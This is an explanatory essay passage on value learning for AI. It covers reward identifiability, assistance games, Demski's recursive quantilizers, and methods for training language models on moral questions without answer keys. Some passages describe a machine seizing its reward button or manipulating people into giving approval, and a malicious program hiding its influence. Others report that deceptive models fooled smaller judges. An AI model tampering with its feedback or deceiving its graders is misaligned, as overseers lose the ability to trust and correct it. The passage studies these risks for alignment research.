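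A realistic account of a person is probably much longer. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to specify the size of many such biases. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that a realistic account is longer is informal, because nobody has formally defined a realistic planner. Their results also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could contrive a language in which the right answer had the shortest program.

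Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the machine needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about what people want or what counts as rational that observation alone can't supply. These could be modest. For example, almost everyone would accept that the diner does better than chance at getting what they want, and this assumption would rule out the second row. People often agree when they judge each other's mistakes, which suggests that they already share assumptions of this kind. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, so the choice of assumptions may depend on who makes it.

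### What perfect data would leave open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) studied an easier case, in which the error model is correct and the data unlimited. They worked out which reward functions the machine still could not tell apart. The table gives some of their results for a single, known environment.

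| Data | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Which actions are best in each situation | Every reward function with the same best actions |
| Boltzmann choices, with β known | Shaping, and how reward is split between an action's possible results |
| Boltzmann comparisons of any two stretches of behaviour, with β known | Only rewards for impossible events |
| Comparisons of the same kind without errors | At least the scale of the rewards, and sometimes more |

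Shaping adds a bonus for arriving in a situation and an equal penalty for leaving it, after adjusting for how much less the person values later rewards. The two cancel out, so the best course of action stays the same.

Surprisingly, comparisons with errors reveal more than comparisons without them. If the diner always says that the vegetarian meal is better, the machine learns only the order. If the diner says so 88% of the time and β = 1, the machine can infer that the gap is 2. But this works only if people's errors really follow the Boltzmann formula. (People who compare two answers from a language model provide similar data.)

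The remaining ambiguity is often harmless, because a machine that only needs to find the best actions in the same environment can use any reward function that ranks those actions highest. It becomes a problem when the environment changes. Suppose a restaurant offers a chef's surprise, which is meat half the time and vegetarian the other half. One reward function values a vegetarian surprise at 10 and a meat surprise at −10, and another reverses these values. Both give the order an average value of 0, so both predict the same choices. If a new chef makes the surprise vegetarian 90% of the time, ordering it is worth 8 on the first function and −8 on the second.

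Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the data don't determine how reward is split between an action's results, the learned reward function can assign any value to actions whose results have different probabilities in the new environment. Their proof allows the reward for a dish to depend on how the diner came to get it, so watching the diner order ordinary meat dishes wouldn't help. A simpler kind of reward function would avoid this ambiguity, but choosing it requires assuming something about what the diner cares about. Watching people in several environments can also narrow the possibilities.

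Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that people are rarely perfectly rational or Boltzmann-rational, so the error model will usually be somewhat wrong. In later work, Skalse and Alessandro Abate found that even a slightly wrong model of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward function.

### Machines that stay unsure and ask

A machine that can't be certain what people want could take its uncertainty into account. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues proposed treating the problem as a game between a person and a machine, in which both try to maximise the person's reward function but only the person knows what it is. Researchers now call these assistance games.

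Suppose a machine orders for the diner and has credence 0.7 that the diner wants the vegetarian meal. The right meal has a value of 10, the wrong one has a value of −20, and interrupting the diner with a question reduces the value by 1. Ordering the vegetarian meal without asking has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. Asking first has a value of 10 − 1 = 9 if the diner answers correctly, so the machine should ask unless its credence exceeds about 0.97. A machine can have a similar reason to let people switch it off, because their wish to do so is evidence that it is about to do something they don't want.

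The machine still needs a prior over reward functions and a model of the errors in the diner's answers. If the diner says "meat" only because the question mentioned it first, a machine that treats the answer as a real preference will order the wrong meal. After a few such answers, it may become confident enough to stop asking. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Smitha Milli and colleagues as showing that a machine with a wrong model of human rewards can make disastrous decisions with high confidence. The machine's uncertainty protects people only while it gives substantial probability to its model being wrong.

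The standard game also assumes that the person has a fixed reward function and knows it. A diner with credence 0.2 in theory A doesn't know how much the animal's suffering matters. They can tell the machine what they feel like eating, but if they want the morally best meal, they aren't sure which one that is.

### Whether preferences are the right target

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that designers should not treat human preferences as basic. They oppose the view that a machine should maximise the satisfaction of the preferences of the person it serves, or of their combined preferences if it serves many people.

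They argue that preferences leave out much of what people value. Two diners may both prefer a vegetarian meal, one out of concern for animals and the other for religious reasons, but they would react differently to meat grown in a laboratory. Some values, perhaps loyalty and honesty, may also be impossible to compare on a single scale, in which case no reward function can represent them faithfully. Expected utility theory doesn't help determine which preferences are moral, because it only requires preferences to be consistent, and cruel preferences can meet that requirement.

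*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people partly form their preferences while interacting with a machine. A machine could then satisfy the diner's preferences perfectly by first persuading the diner to want whatever is easiest to provide. If we measured only how well preferences were satisfied, this machine would do as well as one that respected the diner's judgement.

Defenders of preferences can accept many of these points. In 2019 Russell, who supports the approach, had already discussed cruel preferences, changing preferences and the difficulty of inferring preferences from behaviour. A defender can also define "preference" broadly enough to include everything a person cares about, including their moral views and how they want their own wishes to change. Under that definition the two diners have different preferences, which a machine could discover by offering them laboratory-grown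 meat. A diner's objection to being manipulated also counts as a preference.

There is also a political argument for targeting preferences. Any other target requires someone to decide which of the diner's wishes the machine should override, and that person may be wrong or self-interested. This is a strong reason to give people's wishes a lot of weight in matters that mainly affect themselves, but a weaker one when the choice harms others. If theory A is true, a machine that correctly infers that the diner wants the meat, and orders it, helps the diner do something wrong.

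Defenders could respond that the target should be what the diner would want after careful reflection. That target is more plausible morally but harder to learn, because the diner's orders show only what they want now.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead have machines follow standards suited to their social role, such as that of an assistant, and have the people affected negotiate those standards. A good assistant might book someone a table at a steakhouse but refuse to help them torture an animal, whatever they prefer. Defenders of preferences can ask what the negotiators would base their agreement on, if not their preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can answer that people often negotiate by giving reasons, and change what they want as a result. Animals can't take part in the negotiation, so their interests would count only if someone involved spoke up for them.

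## Learning values when no fixed target is assumed

A machine that aims at what the diner would want after careful reflection has a target, even though nobody can observe it. The best-known proposal of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put forward in 2004. Roughly, the machine should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and then act where those wishes agree.

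On this view, the machine can be wrong about the diner. But nobody can consult the wiser diner to check, so the target does not provide ground truth. There may also be more than one wiser diner, because people can reach different conclusions by hearing the same arguments in a different order. Wiser people may also disagree with each other, and reflection can even increase disagreement, as it did for the two diners in the model of reflective equilibrium. A machine that acted only on shared conclusions could not help people with the questions that divided them. Nobody knows whether more knowledge would remove most such disagreements, though a defender of this view can hope it would.

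Other researchers study how people or machines could revise their values in an orderly way even if there is no fixed target for the revisions to get closer to.

### Who minds the washing-up more

Utilities derived from gambles have no common unit, so adding two people's utilities requires first deciding how to convert one into the other. Narens and Skyrms (2018), in *Accommodation dynamics for comparing utilities with others*, describe how a couple, Adam and Eve, could settle on a conversion between themselves. Adam offers to wash the dishes because he thinks Eve hates it more than he does. Even if he knows all her preferences, he can't work out from them how many units of his utility equal one of hers.

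Harsanyi had suggested that Adam can also compare being himself in one situation with being Eve in another. These comparisons imply a ratio, which Narens and Skyrms call a tradeoff constant:

a = (Eve's best outcome − Eve's worst outcome) / (Adam's best outcome − Adam's worst outcome)

All four values are Adam's estimates on a single scale, and changing its zero or unit does not affect the ratio. Eve has her own estimate, e, of the same ratio.

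Suppose the only outcomes for each person are washing up and not washing up. Adam thinks Eve's stake is half of his, so a = 0.5. Eve thinks her stake is 1.7 times his, so e = 1.7. Each therefore thinks the other should wash up. In each round of discussion, Adam moves his estimate an eighth of the way towards Eve's, and Eve moves hers a quarter of the way towards his.

| Round | Adam's estimate | Eve's estimate | Gap |
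|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 1.70 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 1.40 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 1.21 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 0.29 |
| Limit | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

The gap shrinks to five eighths of its size in each round and is about 0.01 after ten rounds. They meet at about 0.9, where Eve's stake counts as slightly smaller than Adam's, so she washes up. If Adam had moved a quarter of the gap each round and Eve an eighth, they would have met at 1.3, and he would have washed up. In both versions, whoever gives way faster washes up, even though neither person minds washing up any more or less than before.

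Narens and Skyrms prove that the couple converges under much weaker conditions. The new gap must depend continuously on the old one, and must be smaller whenever the old one is above zero. The gaps then keep shrinking towards some limit. By continuity, a gap of that size would stay the same in the next round, so the limit must be zero. With suitable moves, the couple can converge on any ratio between their starting estimates.

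Narens and Luce (1983), in *How We May Have Been Misled into Believing in the Interpersonal Comparability*, raised the possibility that when two people agree on which of them minds something more, their agreement is a convention that they mistake for a fact. They proposed a test that involves a third person. Suppose Adam and Eve agree to multiply Eve's utilities by 2 to convert them into Adam's, and Adam and Susanne agree to multiply Adam's by 2 to convert them into Susanne's. If both agreements are correct, Eve's utilities should be multiplied by 4 to convert them into Susanne's. If Eve and Susanne have separately settled on 3, the three agreements cannot all be correct.

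This test is weaker than it looks, because people can also misjudge things that are real. Three hikers who estimate the distances between villages in pairs might also produce inconsistent figures. Convergence isn't evidence of either a fact or a convention, because two people with imperfect information about a real quantity might also average their estimates. Narens and Skyrms accept that their mathematics does not depend on whether people are deceiving themselves.

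The method lets people use their disagreement as a feedback signal, but agreement doesn't guarantee a good result. Adam can exploit Eve's willingness to compromise by pretending to be stubborn. Two people could also agree perfectly about their stakes in robbing a bank without consulting the bank's customers.

### Past, present and future selves

A person's values also change over time, so her past, present and future selves can disagree in a similar way. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that she take a weighted average of these selves' credences and, separately, of their utilities, then choose the option with the highest expected utility.

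Suppose someone is choosing how much of her income to put into a pension.

| | Future self | Present self | Past self | Equal weights | Weights of 50%, 25% and 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save 15% | 10 | 6 | 3 | 6.33 | 7.25 |
| Save 10% | 4 | 9 | 7 | 6.67 | 6.00 |

She should save 10% if her three selves have equal weight, but 15% if her future self has half the weight. If the other two selves share the remaining weight equally, the answer changes once her future self has more than about 37% of the weight.

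Pettigrew offers considerations for choosing the weights, but no exact formula. A person's past self deserves more weight if it made sacrifices for who she is now. Someone who has practised the French horn since childhood should therefore hesitate before dropping music for physics. A future self deserves more weight if it shares more of her present beliefs, hopes and values, so selves in the near future usually get more weight than distant ones.

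Averaging credences and utilities separately has the awkward consequence that an option's value can depend on how finely we describe its outcomes. Suppose one self is sure that any rain will be light, and assigns a utility of 0 to light rain and −10 to heavy rain. Another is sure that any rain will be heavy, but assigns 0 to both. If we describe the outcome as "a walk in the rain", both selves value it at 0, and so does their average. If we distinguish light rain from heavy rain, the averages give heavy rain a probability of 0.5 and a utility of −5, so the walk is worth −2.5. Pettigrew proposes describing the possibilities so finely that further distinctions make no difference, but it is unclear whether such a description always exists.

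The pension example also assumes that all three selves use the same unit of value, which raises Adam and Eve's problem again. Nor does the method favour better values over worse ones. Under this method, a diner who expects to become cruel to animals should give that future self some say in what to order tonight. Pettigrew can reply that a self so unlike the present one would get little weight, but so would a future self who had become much kinder.

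### Feedback at every level

Adam, Eve and the saver all combine values that they already have. Abram Demski, who worked at the same institute as Yudkowsky, wanted a theory of how a machine could improve on what its teachers tell it. The main example in his series of posts *Pointing at Normativity* is learning a language. Children learn to speak correctly even though adults make mistakes and nobody can state all the rules of grammar. No textbook, speaker or collection of sentences is the final authority on correct English, but each provides some information about it, and pupils sometimes write better than their teachers.

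Jérémy, who reviewed the proposal in 2021 with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, objected that no single norm governs language. Journalists and novelists follow different standards for handling facts, so "better English" may only mean doing better at many separate tasks. This objection seems right, and it applies to morality too if people expect different things of a judge and a friend. The main point, that people can learn standards without an answer key, still holds.

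Engineers usually train a machine to reduce a loss function, a formula that scores how badly the machine is doing. *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, one of Demski's posts, argues that designers mean to indicate only the rough direction in which good results lie, but such a formula defines exactly what counts as good. If the machine instead learns what to aim at, somebody still has to specify how it should learn that, and this specification can also be wrong. The table shows feedback the diner might give at successive levels.

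| Level | Question | Feedback from the diner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What should the machine order? | "That soup was too salty." |
| 2 | What does the diner value? | "I care more about the animal than about the price." |
| 3 | How should the machine learn what the diner values? | "Ignore what I order when I'm tired." |
| 4 | How should it judge ways of learning this? | "Distrust any method that always finds I agree with you." |

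Demski wants a machine that can learn at all these levels and treats no feedback as certain. People can express doubt when they give feedback, and the machine can later reinterpret what they meant. Since people can comment on only a few levels, the machine has to apply what it learns at one level to others. A warning against flattery, for instance, applies both to its answers and to its methods for judging answers.

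People should also be able to criticise how the machine reached an answer, even if the answer was right. For example, the machine might order the correct meal after asking a leading question. A separate overseer could receive such criticism, but nobody could then correct the overseer in the same way. Demski therefore wants feedback to apply to the whole process.

Ordinary Bayesian updating handles this kind of criticism badly. Suppose a machine assigns credence 0.6 to an honest way of interpreting the diner and 0.2 to each of two nearly identical manipulative ones. If the diner rules out one of the manipulative interpretations, the remaining credences scale up to add to 1, so the credence in the other manipulative interpretation rises from 0.2 to 0.25. A sensible learner would instead become more suspicious of it.

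### Recursive quantilizers, step by step

Demski's first attempt at such a learner uses quantilizers. A program that always picks the highest-scoring option will often pick one that scores well only because of a scoring error. A quantilizer instead starts from a source of options that are rarely catastrophic, ranks them by score, and picks one at random from the top fraction. If 0.1% of the options are catastrophic and it picks from the top 10%, the chance of a catastrophe is at most 0.1% / 10%, or 1%.

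*Recursive Quantilizers II*, in which Demski revised the design, applies this method to question-answering programs. In the ideal version, with unlimited computing power, the procedure works as follows:

1. People supply a source of candidate programs that they believe is rarely dangerous, together with a scoring function based on their feedback. The feedback includes examples of good and bad reasoning as well as good and bad answers.
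2. The procedure keeps the top-scoring fraction of the candidates.
3. It draws two of the remaining candidates at random. It asks one for a better source of candidates and the other for a better scoring function.
4. It applies the new scoring function to the new source and again keeps the top fraction.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until another round makes no difference to the mix of candidates. People can then put their real questions to a program drawn from that mix.

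No candidate scores itself, because the source and the scoring function come from separate draws.

Suppose the diner's feedback is "always order me what my brother orders". The original scoring function applies this literally, marking down any candidate that does something else. A later scoring function, from a candidate that models people better, might allow an exception when the brother orders a dish the diner is allergic to. If the final program does something stupid, the diner can add a complaint to the feedback and restart from step 1, where the scoring function must apply the complaint literally. So the diner's words always affect the result, even though later rounds can reinterpret them.

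A practical version would have to use approximations that need less computation and accept new feedback partway through. Demski warns that a partly improved program could then ignore a correction because it is sure that people are mistaken.

### Bad starting points and hard questions

The procedure stops when the candidates approve of candidates like themselves, which a group with bad values could also do. Demski expects many different value systems to be stable in this way. A poor scoring function in one round may select a poor candidate, which then proposes the next scoring function, and the procedure may not reverse the decline. The review by Jérémy similarly notes that a process that examines itself depends heavily on its prior, and that different processes need not reach the same conclusions. Reflective equilibrium has the same weakness, since its conclusions can also depend on the beliefs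 it starts from.

In an earlier version of the design, a malicious program in the original mix could hide its influence by choosing harmless-looking successors with subtle faults and then disappearing. Feedback against it at the end would have no effect because it was no longer there. The revised design lets people's feedback apply from the beginning, but this helps only if they can recognise a malicious program.

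Repetition also weakens the safety guarantee. If a quantilizer's output has up to a 1% chance of catastrophe and another quantilizer selects from the top 10% of that output, the upper limit on that chance rises to 10%. After one more round there is no guarantee. Demski hoped that each round would get better at detecting danger. If the added risk started at 1% and halved each round, for example, the total would never exceed 2%. But he could not show that the risk would fall fast enough, and he came to doubt that quantilizers were the right starting point.

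One suggested repair is to consider only candidates close to the current program and to stop when none is clearly better. But "close" is hard to define safely, because two programs could give the same answers to almost every question and still recommend opposite scoring functions for the next round.

A reviewer for the *Alignment Newsletter* objected instead that people are bad at judging abstract questions about how to learn, and overlook considerations that would be obvious in a concrete case. The diner can easily say that the soup was too salty, but may have nothing sensible to say at level 4, let alone level 7. Demski answered that the machine has to be able to accept feedback at every level, but people don't have to give it at every level. If people struggle above level 5 because they can't keep so many levels in mind, the machine should work out what they would say with better memories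 rather than copy their confusion.

This answer brings back something like extrapolated volition, since it relies on what people would say if they could think better. It also has to assume which changes to a person's thinking are improvements. More memory is a fairly uncontroversial improvement, but it might not settle questions on which people with excellent memories disagree.

The reviewer also doubted that machines need to learn at every level, and suggested that designers could use a fixed, imperfect way of interpreting people, make the machine fall back on a safe default in unfamiliar situations, and gradually extend the list of familiar ones. Demski replied that fixed interpretations fail as machines become more capable. The Boltzmann model, for example, is wrong wherever most people make the same mistake. The reviewer's approach is much easier to try, but it depends on people noticing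 such failures in time to fix them.

### Feedback as a message

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, suggested a simpler way to interpret imperfect feedback. His communication prior assumes that the person giving feedback is trying to communicate. The machine should account for both what would make the diner's words true and what the diner would have said if they had meant something else.

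Suppose the diner asks for "something without meat", and the machine starts with credence 0.5 that any vegetarian dish will do and 0.5 that they want a vegan one. The literal request fits both, but someone who wanted a vegan dish would probably have said so. If a diner who wanted a vegan dish would say only "without meat" 10% of the time, and one happy with any vegetarian dish would always say it, the credence that any vegetarian dish will do rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 0.91. Wentworth proposed treating even the machine's own source code as a message, because its designers chose it hoping to produce a certain result. A machine could then recognise some of the errors in its code.

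Demski agreed that people's feedback is an attempt to communicate and that his own model left this out. He worried that the method builds in one model of how people communicate, and that the machine could not learn to correct faults in that model. Treating the code as a message might let the machine correct them, but he thought this would be very difficult.

The communication prior still has a target, which is what the diner means, so it works well for a dinner order. It helps less when the diner is torn between theory A and theory B, because an undecided person has no settled message to send.

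### Tampering with the signal

For a machine that learns from feedback, manipulating the feedback may be easier than doing the task well. Suppose the diner presses a button after every meal they like. The presses fit the hypothesis that a good meal is one that suits the diner, but also the hypothesis that a good meal is one followed by a button press. The second hypothesis predicts the presses at least as well, because it describes exactly where the signal comes from. A machine that adopted it would have a reason to take over the button, or to talk the diner into pressing it.

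More presses cannot rule out the hypothesis that a good meal is whatever leads to a press. Demski therefore proposes "complete feedback", which lets people comment on any claim or hypothesis the machine uses. The diner could tell the machine that this hypothesis is wrong. The machine should also learn to distrust feedback it obtained by manipulating people.

That last requirement is risky because a machine that can dismiss feedback as illegitimate might dismiss a correction it needs. Without that ability, though, it might benefit from manipulating people. Demski leaves open whether a design can avoid both dangers. In the discussion of his proposal, a critic added that training that rewards accurate predictions may gradually undo any edit that makes the machine's predictions worse.

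### Judgements as both evidence and predictions

Demski's later work also questions the division between beliefs and evidence. In the standard Bayesian picture, a person assigns a probability to an event and then observes with certainty whether it happened. The diner's intuition that the meat is wrong fits neither role exactly. It can count as evidence for theory A, but later reflection may overturn it, just as an observation can overturn a prediction. Demski calls anything that can play both roles a judgement.

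He illustrates this with a market in which programs called traders buy and sell shares in claims. Like the diner's betting tickets, a share pays £1 if its claim is true, so its price represents a credence. Suppose one trader checks mathematical proofs and has unlimited money. Once it has a proof of a claim, it buys at any price up to £1, and everyone who bet against the claim loses. A trader based on moral intuition would have limited funds. It might push the price of "ordering the meat is wrong" from 30p to 50p, but would lose money and influence if other traders later pushed the price back down.

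This seems a better description of moral thinking than one in which every intuition has a fixed reliability, because an intuition's influence can change as other judgements come in. But the market still needs a way to determine which traders profit. A critic pointed out that proofs determine this in mathematics, whereas in philosophy only people's initial intuitions seem to. Two diners with different intuitions could then run the same market and arrive at different prices, even on questions that have objective answers. Giving some moral trader unlimited money could prevent this, but somebody would first have to decide which trader deserved it.

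## Training and testing language models on moral questions without an answer key

People ask language models, which are programs trained to predict text, about abortion, meat and family quarrels every day. Training has to reward some answers over others, so the companies that build these models must decide whose moral judgement to trust. One early approach used ordinary people's verdicts as the answer key. In 2021, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a model trained on about 1.7 million human judgements of everyday acts. It gave sensible answers to many new questions, but users soon found that rewording a question could reverse the answer.

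### Human ratings

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same question. Developers use the comparisons to fit a reward model, a second program that gives each answer a number, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Reward models usually rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

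P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers. This is the Boltzmann formula with two options and β = 1. It implies that r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of comparisons that A wins. If A wins 75% of them, its reward is higher by ln 3, or about 1.10.

Suppose 100 raters compare an answer that condemns eating meat with one that defends it, and they split 50–50. The difference in reward between the answers is ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 0. The raters may all have found the answers equally good and chosen at random, or half may have been certain that the first was right and the other half certain that it was wrong. The rewards are the same in either case, so the language model can't learn from them whether the question is trivial or bitterly disputed. Developers could tell these cases apart by showing each rater the same pair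 several times, since indifferent raters would often switch, unlike committed ones. A reward model fitted to everyone's pooled comparisons ignores that information.

Suppose a third answer states only that thoughtful people disagree, and 70% of raters prefer it to each of the other two. Its reward is higher than theirs by ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85, so training makes the model more likely to give it. That may be a good result for a question on which people are divided. But if raters like the answer because it is polite, the model could learn to give it even where one side is clearly right.

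Ratings provide feedback, but they measure approval rather than ground truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) cite research in which training on ratings made models more convincing to people without making them more accurate. In mathematics, people can detect this by checking the answers. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) also point out in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* that the raters are usually a small group of paid contractors, who take instructions from an even smaller group of employees.

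### Written principles

Developers can instead write down how they want a model to behave. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares answers using a list of principles, and its comparisons replace human ones. The list and the model's interpretation of it then take the place of an answer key.

Anthropic published a new version of the constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes itself as a detailed account of the company's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour, and lists several Claude models among its authors. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the document to create synthetic training data and to rank responses. The constitution relies more on reasoning from principles than on rigid rules, but keeps some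 absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons.

Anthropic wants Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent", including when people are uncertain or disagree about morality. Its constitution for Claude treats ethics as an open field of inquiry rather than committing Claude to one moral theory, and suggests that Claude try to have "calibrated uncertainty across ethical and metaethical positions". rickmossart quotes this passage in *Hurtling Forward, Anthropic Views Ethics as an ‘Ongoing Inquiry’* and complains that the guidance should be firmer.

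The complaint has some force, because calibration normally requires ground truth. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain. Moral theories have no such record, so nobody can check whether Claude should give theory A a credence of 0.2 or 0.6. The instruction can still discourage dogmatism and allow Claude to change its mind in response to a good argument. But training will push the model towards some level of confidence that animal welfare matters, whether or not anyone chose that level.

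OpenAI publishes a comparable document, the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls it the company's formal framework for model behaviour. "Formal" here means official rather than mathematical, since the Model Spec and Claude's constitution are both written in ordinary prose. OpenAI wants the framework to be public so that people can understand how its models should behave and help shape that behaviour.

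Klingefjord and colleagues object that written principles are often too vague to determine an answer. They had an earlier Claude model pick the most relevant principle at each turn of an imaginary conversation with a parent whose son refuses to take his Ritalin. It picked one about not giving medical advice and later one about supporting life, liberty and personal security, and nothing in the constitution settled which should take priority. Another constitution, which Anthropic had drawn up from public votes, included the principle of choosing the response with "the most good qualities". A model can follow that principle only by using whatever idea of goodness it already has. The 2026 constitution is much more detailed, but it also leaves more to Claude's judgement.

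### Checklists and model graders

A rubric is a list of things that a good answer should include or avoid, with points for each. A second language model, the grader, checks an answer against every line and adds up the points. Developers use the totals to compare models and, increasingly since 2025, as rewards in training. A simple rubric for advice to the diner might look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
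|---|---|
| Mentions the animal's suffering | +3 |
| Acknowledges that people disagree | +2 |
| Asks about the diner's health | +1 |
| Lectures the diner | −2 |

An answer that mentions the suffering but lectures the diner gets 1 point. An answer that only acknowledges disagreement gets 2, so it ranks higher. If mentioning the suffering were worth 5 points, the ranking would reverse.

People can check most of the grader's work, because whether an answer mentions the animal is close to a matter of fact. The moral judgement is in choosing the criteria and their points, and it replaces the answer key. Someone who accepts theory B might give no points for mentioning the animal's suffering.

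Graders that judge overall quality without a rubric are easier to fool. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) had small models judge answers from larger ones, some of which had instructions to deceive. When the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, the judge's scores identified the honest answers less accurately than random guessing. A detailed rubric might have helped, but Qiu and colleagues didn't test that.

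### Rewarding surprising agreement

Another approach is to ask people for their own answer and for a prediction of what others will say. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, designed a score for questions on which nobody can know the objective truth. The main part of it is

ln(actual share of people giving the answer / share that people predicted)

where the predicted share is an average of everyone's predictions (a geometric average, in the exact version). If 40% of people answer that eating meat is wrong, but they predicted 25%, everyone who gave that answer scores ln(0.40 / 0.25) = ln(1.6), or about 0.47. If 60% give the opposite answer and people predicted 75%, that answer scores about −0.22. A further part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

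The rule encourages honesty because a person's own opinion is evidence of how common that opinion is. Suppose everyone in a town initially thinks it equally likely that 40% or 10% of residents condemn eating meat. By Bayes' rule, a resident who condemns it should give probability 0.8 to the higher figure, and so expect 34% of residents to share this view. Someone who doesn't condemn it should expect only 22%. The resident who condemns it therefore expects to be in a minority, but a larger one than most people predict. If everyone else is honest, this resident can expect a score of about 0.17 for answering truthfully and about −0.12 for lying.

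The score rewards people for reporting what they think, which is useful when they are tempted to give the popular answer. It can't show whether eating meat is wrong. If everyone in the town had picked up the same false belief in childhood, reporting that belief honestly would still be the best strategy.

Qiu and colleagues applied a related method, peer prediction, to language models. It involves a source, a target and an expert, all of them models. The source's score is

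log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

where the expert supplies both probabilities. If seeing the source's answer raises the expert's probability for the target's answer from 0.2 to 0.5, the source scores ln(2.5), or about 0.92. The idea is that a well-informed answer helps the expert predict what others will say, including their mistakes. When all the models share the same prior, honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that no model gains by lying if the others are honest. Qiu and colleagues also proved an approximate version for large groups with different priors. Neither theorem covers models that collude.

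They then trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 50,000 deceptive answers and tried to repair the damage. For each question, they compared answers from four copies of the original model, one of which they had instructed to deceive. They used 120,000 pairs of answers to train the damaged model to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The model recovered most of its lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. In separate tests, peer prediction could still distinguish honest from deceptive answers when the models giving them were over 100 times larger than the expert.

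The experiments used 37,079 questions from 85 fields, including philosophy and law, all with answers that a program could check. Peer prediction did not use those answers, but Qiu and colleagues needed them to find out that it worked. On a moral question, models may agree only because they learned from the same texts, and peer prediction would reward that agreement too.

### Searching for consistent answers

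A model can also label its own examples. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, start with a pretrained model, one that has learned to predict text but has had no training on human ratings. They search for a set of "true" and "false" labels with the highest value of

U = α × (sum of log P(each label | all the other labels)) − (number of contradictions)

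The first term is high when the model can predict each label from the rest, and α sets how much this counts. The search works as follows:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most probable given the other labels.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent combinations and keep the one with the highest score.
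4. Keep the change if it raises U. If it lowers U, keep it only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.
5. Return to step 2.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with two pairs of opposite claims about which act is more harmless: lying or honesty, and cheating on a software test or writing correct code. Exactly one claim in each pair must be labelled "true", but labels that favour lying and cheating are as logically consistent as labels that favour honesty and correct code. The labels favouring honesty and correct code score higher only because of the model's existing idea of harm. Coherence alone also could not decide between the two diners' positions in reflective equilibrium.

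After the search, Wen and colleagues trained the model on its own labels. The table shows its accuracy on new examples.

| Task | Own labels | Comparison labels | Source of the comparison labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% | Answer key |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% | Answer key |
| Did a man or a woman write this blog post? | 79.7% | 80.5% | Authors' own reports |
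| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% | One human rater per example |

People scored about 60% on the blog posts, so the model's own labels brought out an ability that human labels would have missed. None of the tasks was a moral question in the ordinary sense. The closest was comparing responses by helpfulness and harmlessness. Accuracy on that task meant agreement with a majority vote among four people, so the 68% doesn't measure how often the model was right about harm.

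Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. The model labelled 5,000 pairs of responses by which was more helpful, harmless and honest, and the researchers trained a reward model on those labels. On average, the resulting assistant scored about as well as one trained on high-quality human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. Another reward model assigned these scores, so the result shows that the two training methods met an existing standard about equally well.

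The method did no better than chance in one test, in which Wen and colleagues pretended to prefer any poem that mentioned the sun and asked the model which of two poems was better. It failed because nothing led the model to connect quality with the sun. If the correct moral view were unusual and rare in human writing, the method would likely miss it for the same reason.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It defines coherence as the joint probability that a pretrained model assigns to its own answers across many contexts. The most coherent set of answers is the one with the shortest description given the pretrained model, so preferring it guards against overfitting. The pretrained model provides the prior, and the paper argues that no better prior is available in practice because the model was trained on the largest sample of data.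 This is reassuring for mathematics, since people have written down many correct solutions, but on moral questions the prior reflects what people have approved and condemned in writing.

The theory also covers debate, in which models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. According to the paper, debate and similar methods have matched training on ground-truth labels in tests where the questions had known answers. If two models debated the diner's meal, the judge's verdict would show which model was more persuasive, but we would still need a reason to think that the better moral view is easier to defend.

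### Confidence where there is no answer

Canavan and colleagues tested whether several methods of this kind can recognise when a question has no definite answer. They mixed solutions to maths problems with liberal and conservative claims about how politics ought to be. A good method would give correct solutions very high scores, incorrect ones very low scores and the political claims intermediate scores.

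Some methods separated correct from incorrect solutions well. To compare confidence, Canavan and colleagues measured how much of the total spread in scores came from the maths problems. A figure of 50% would mean equal confidence about politics and maths, and no method without labels for the task reached 60%. The tests left out Wen and colleagues' full procedure but included a related method that takes less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy.

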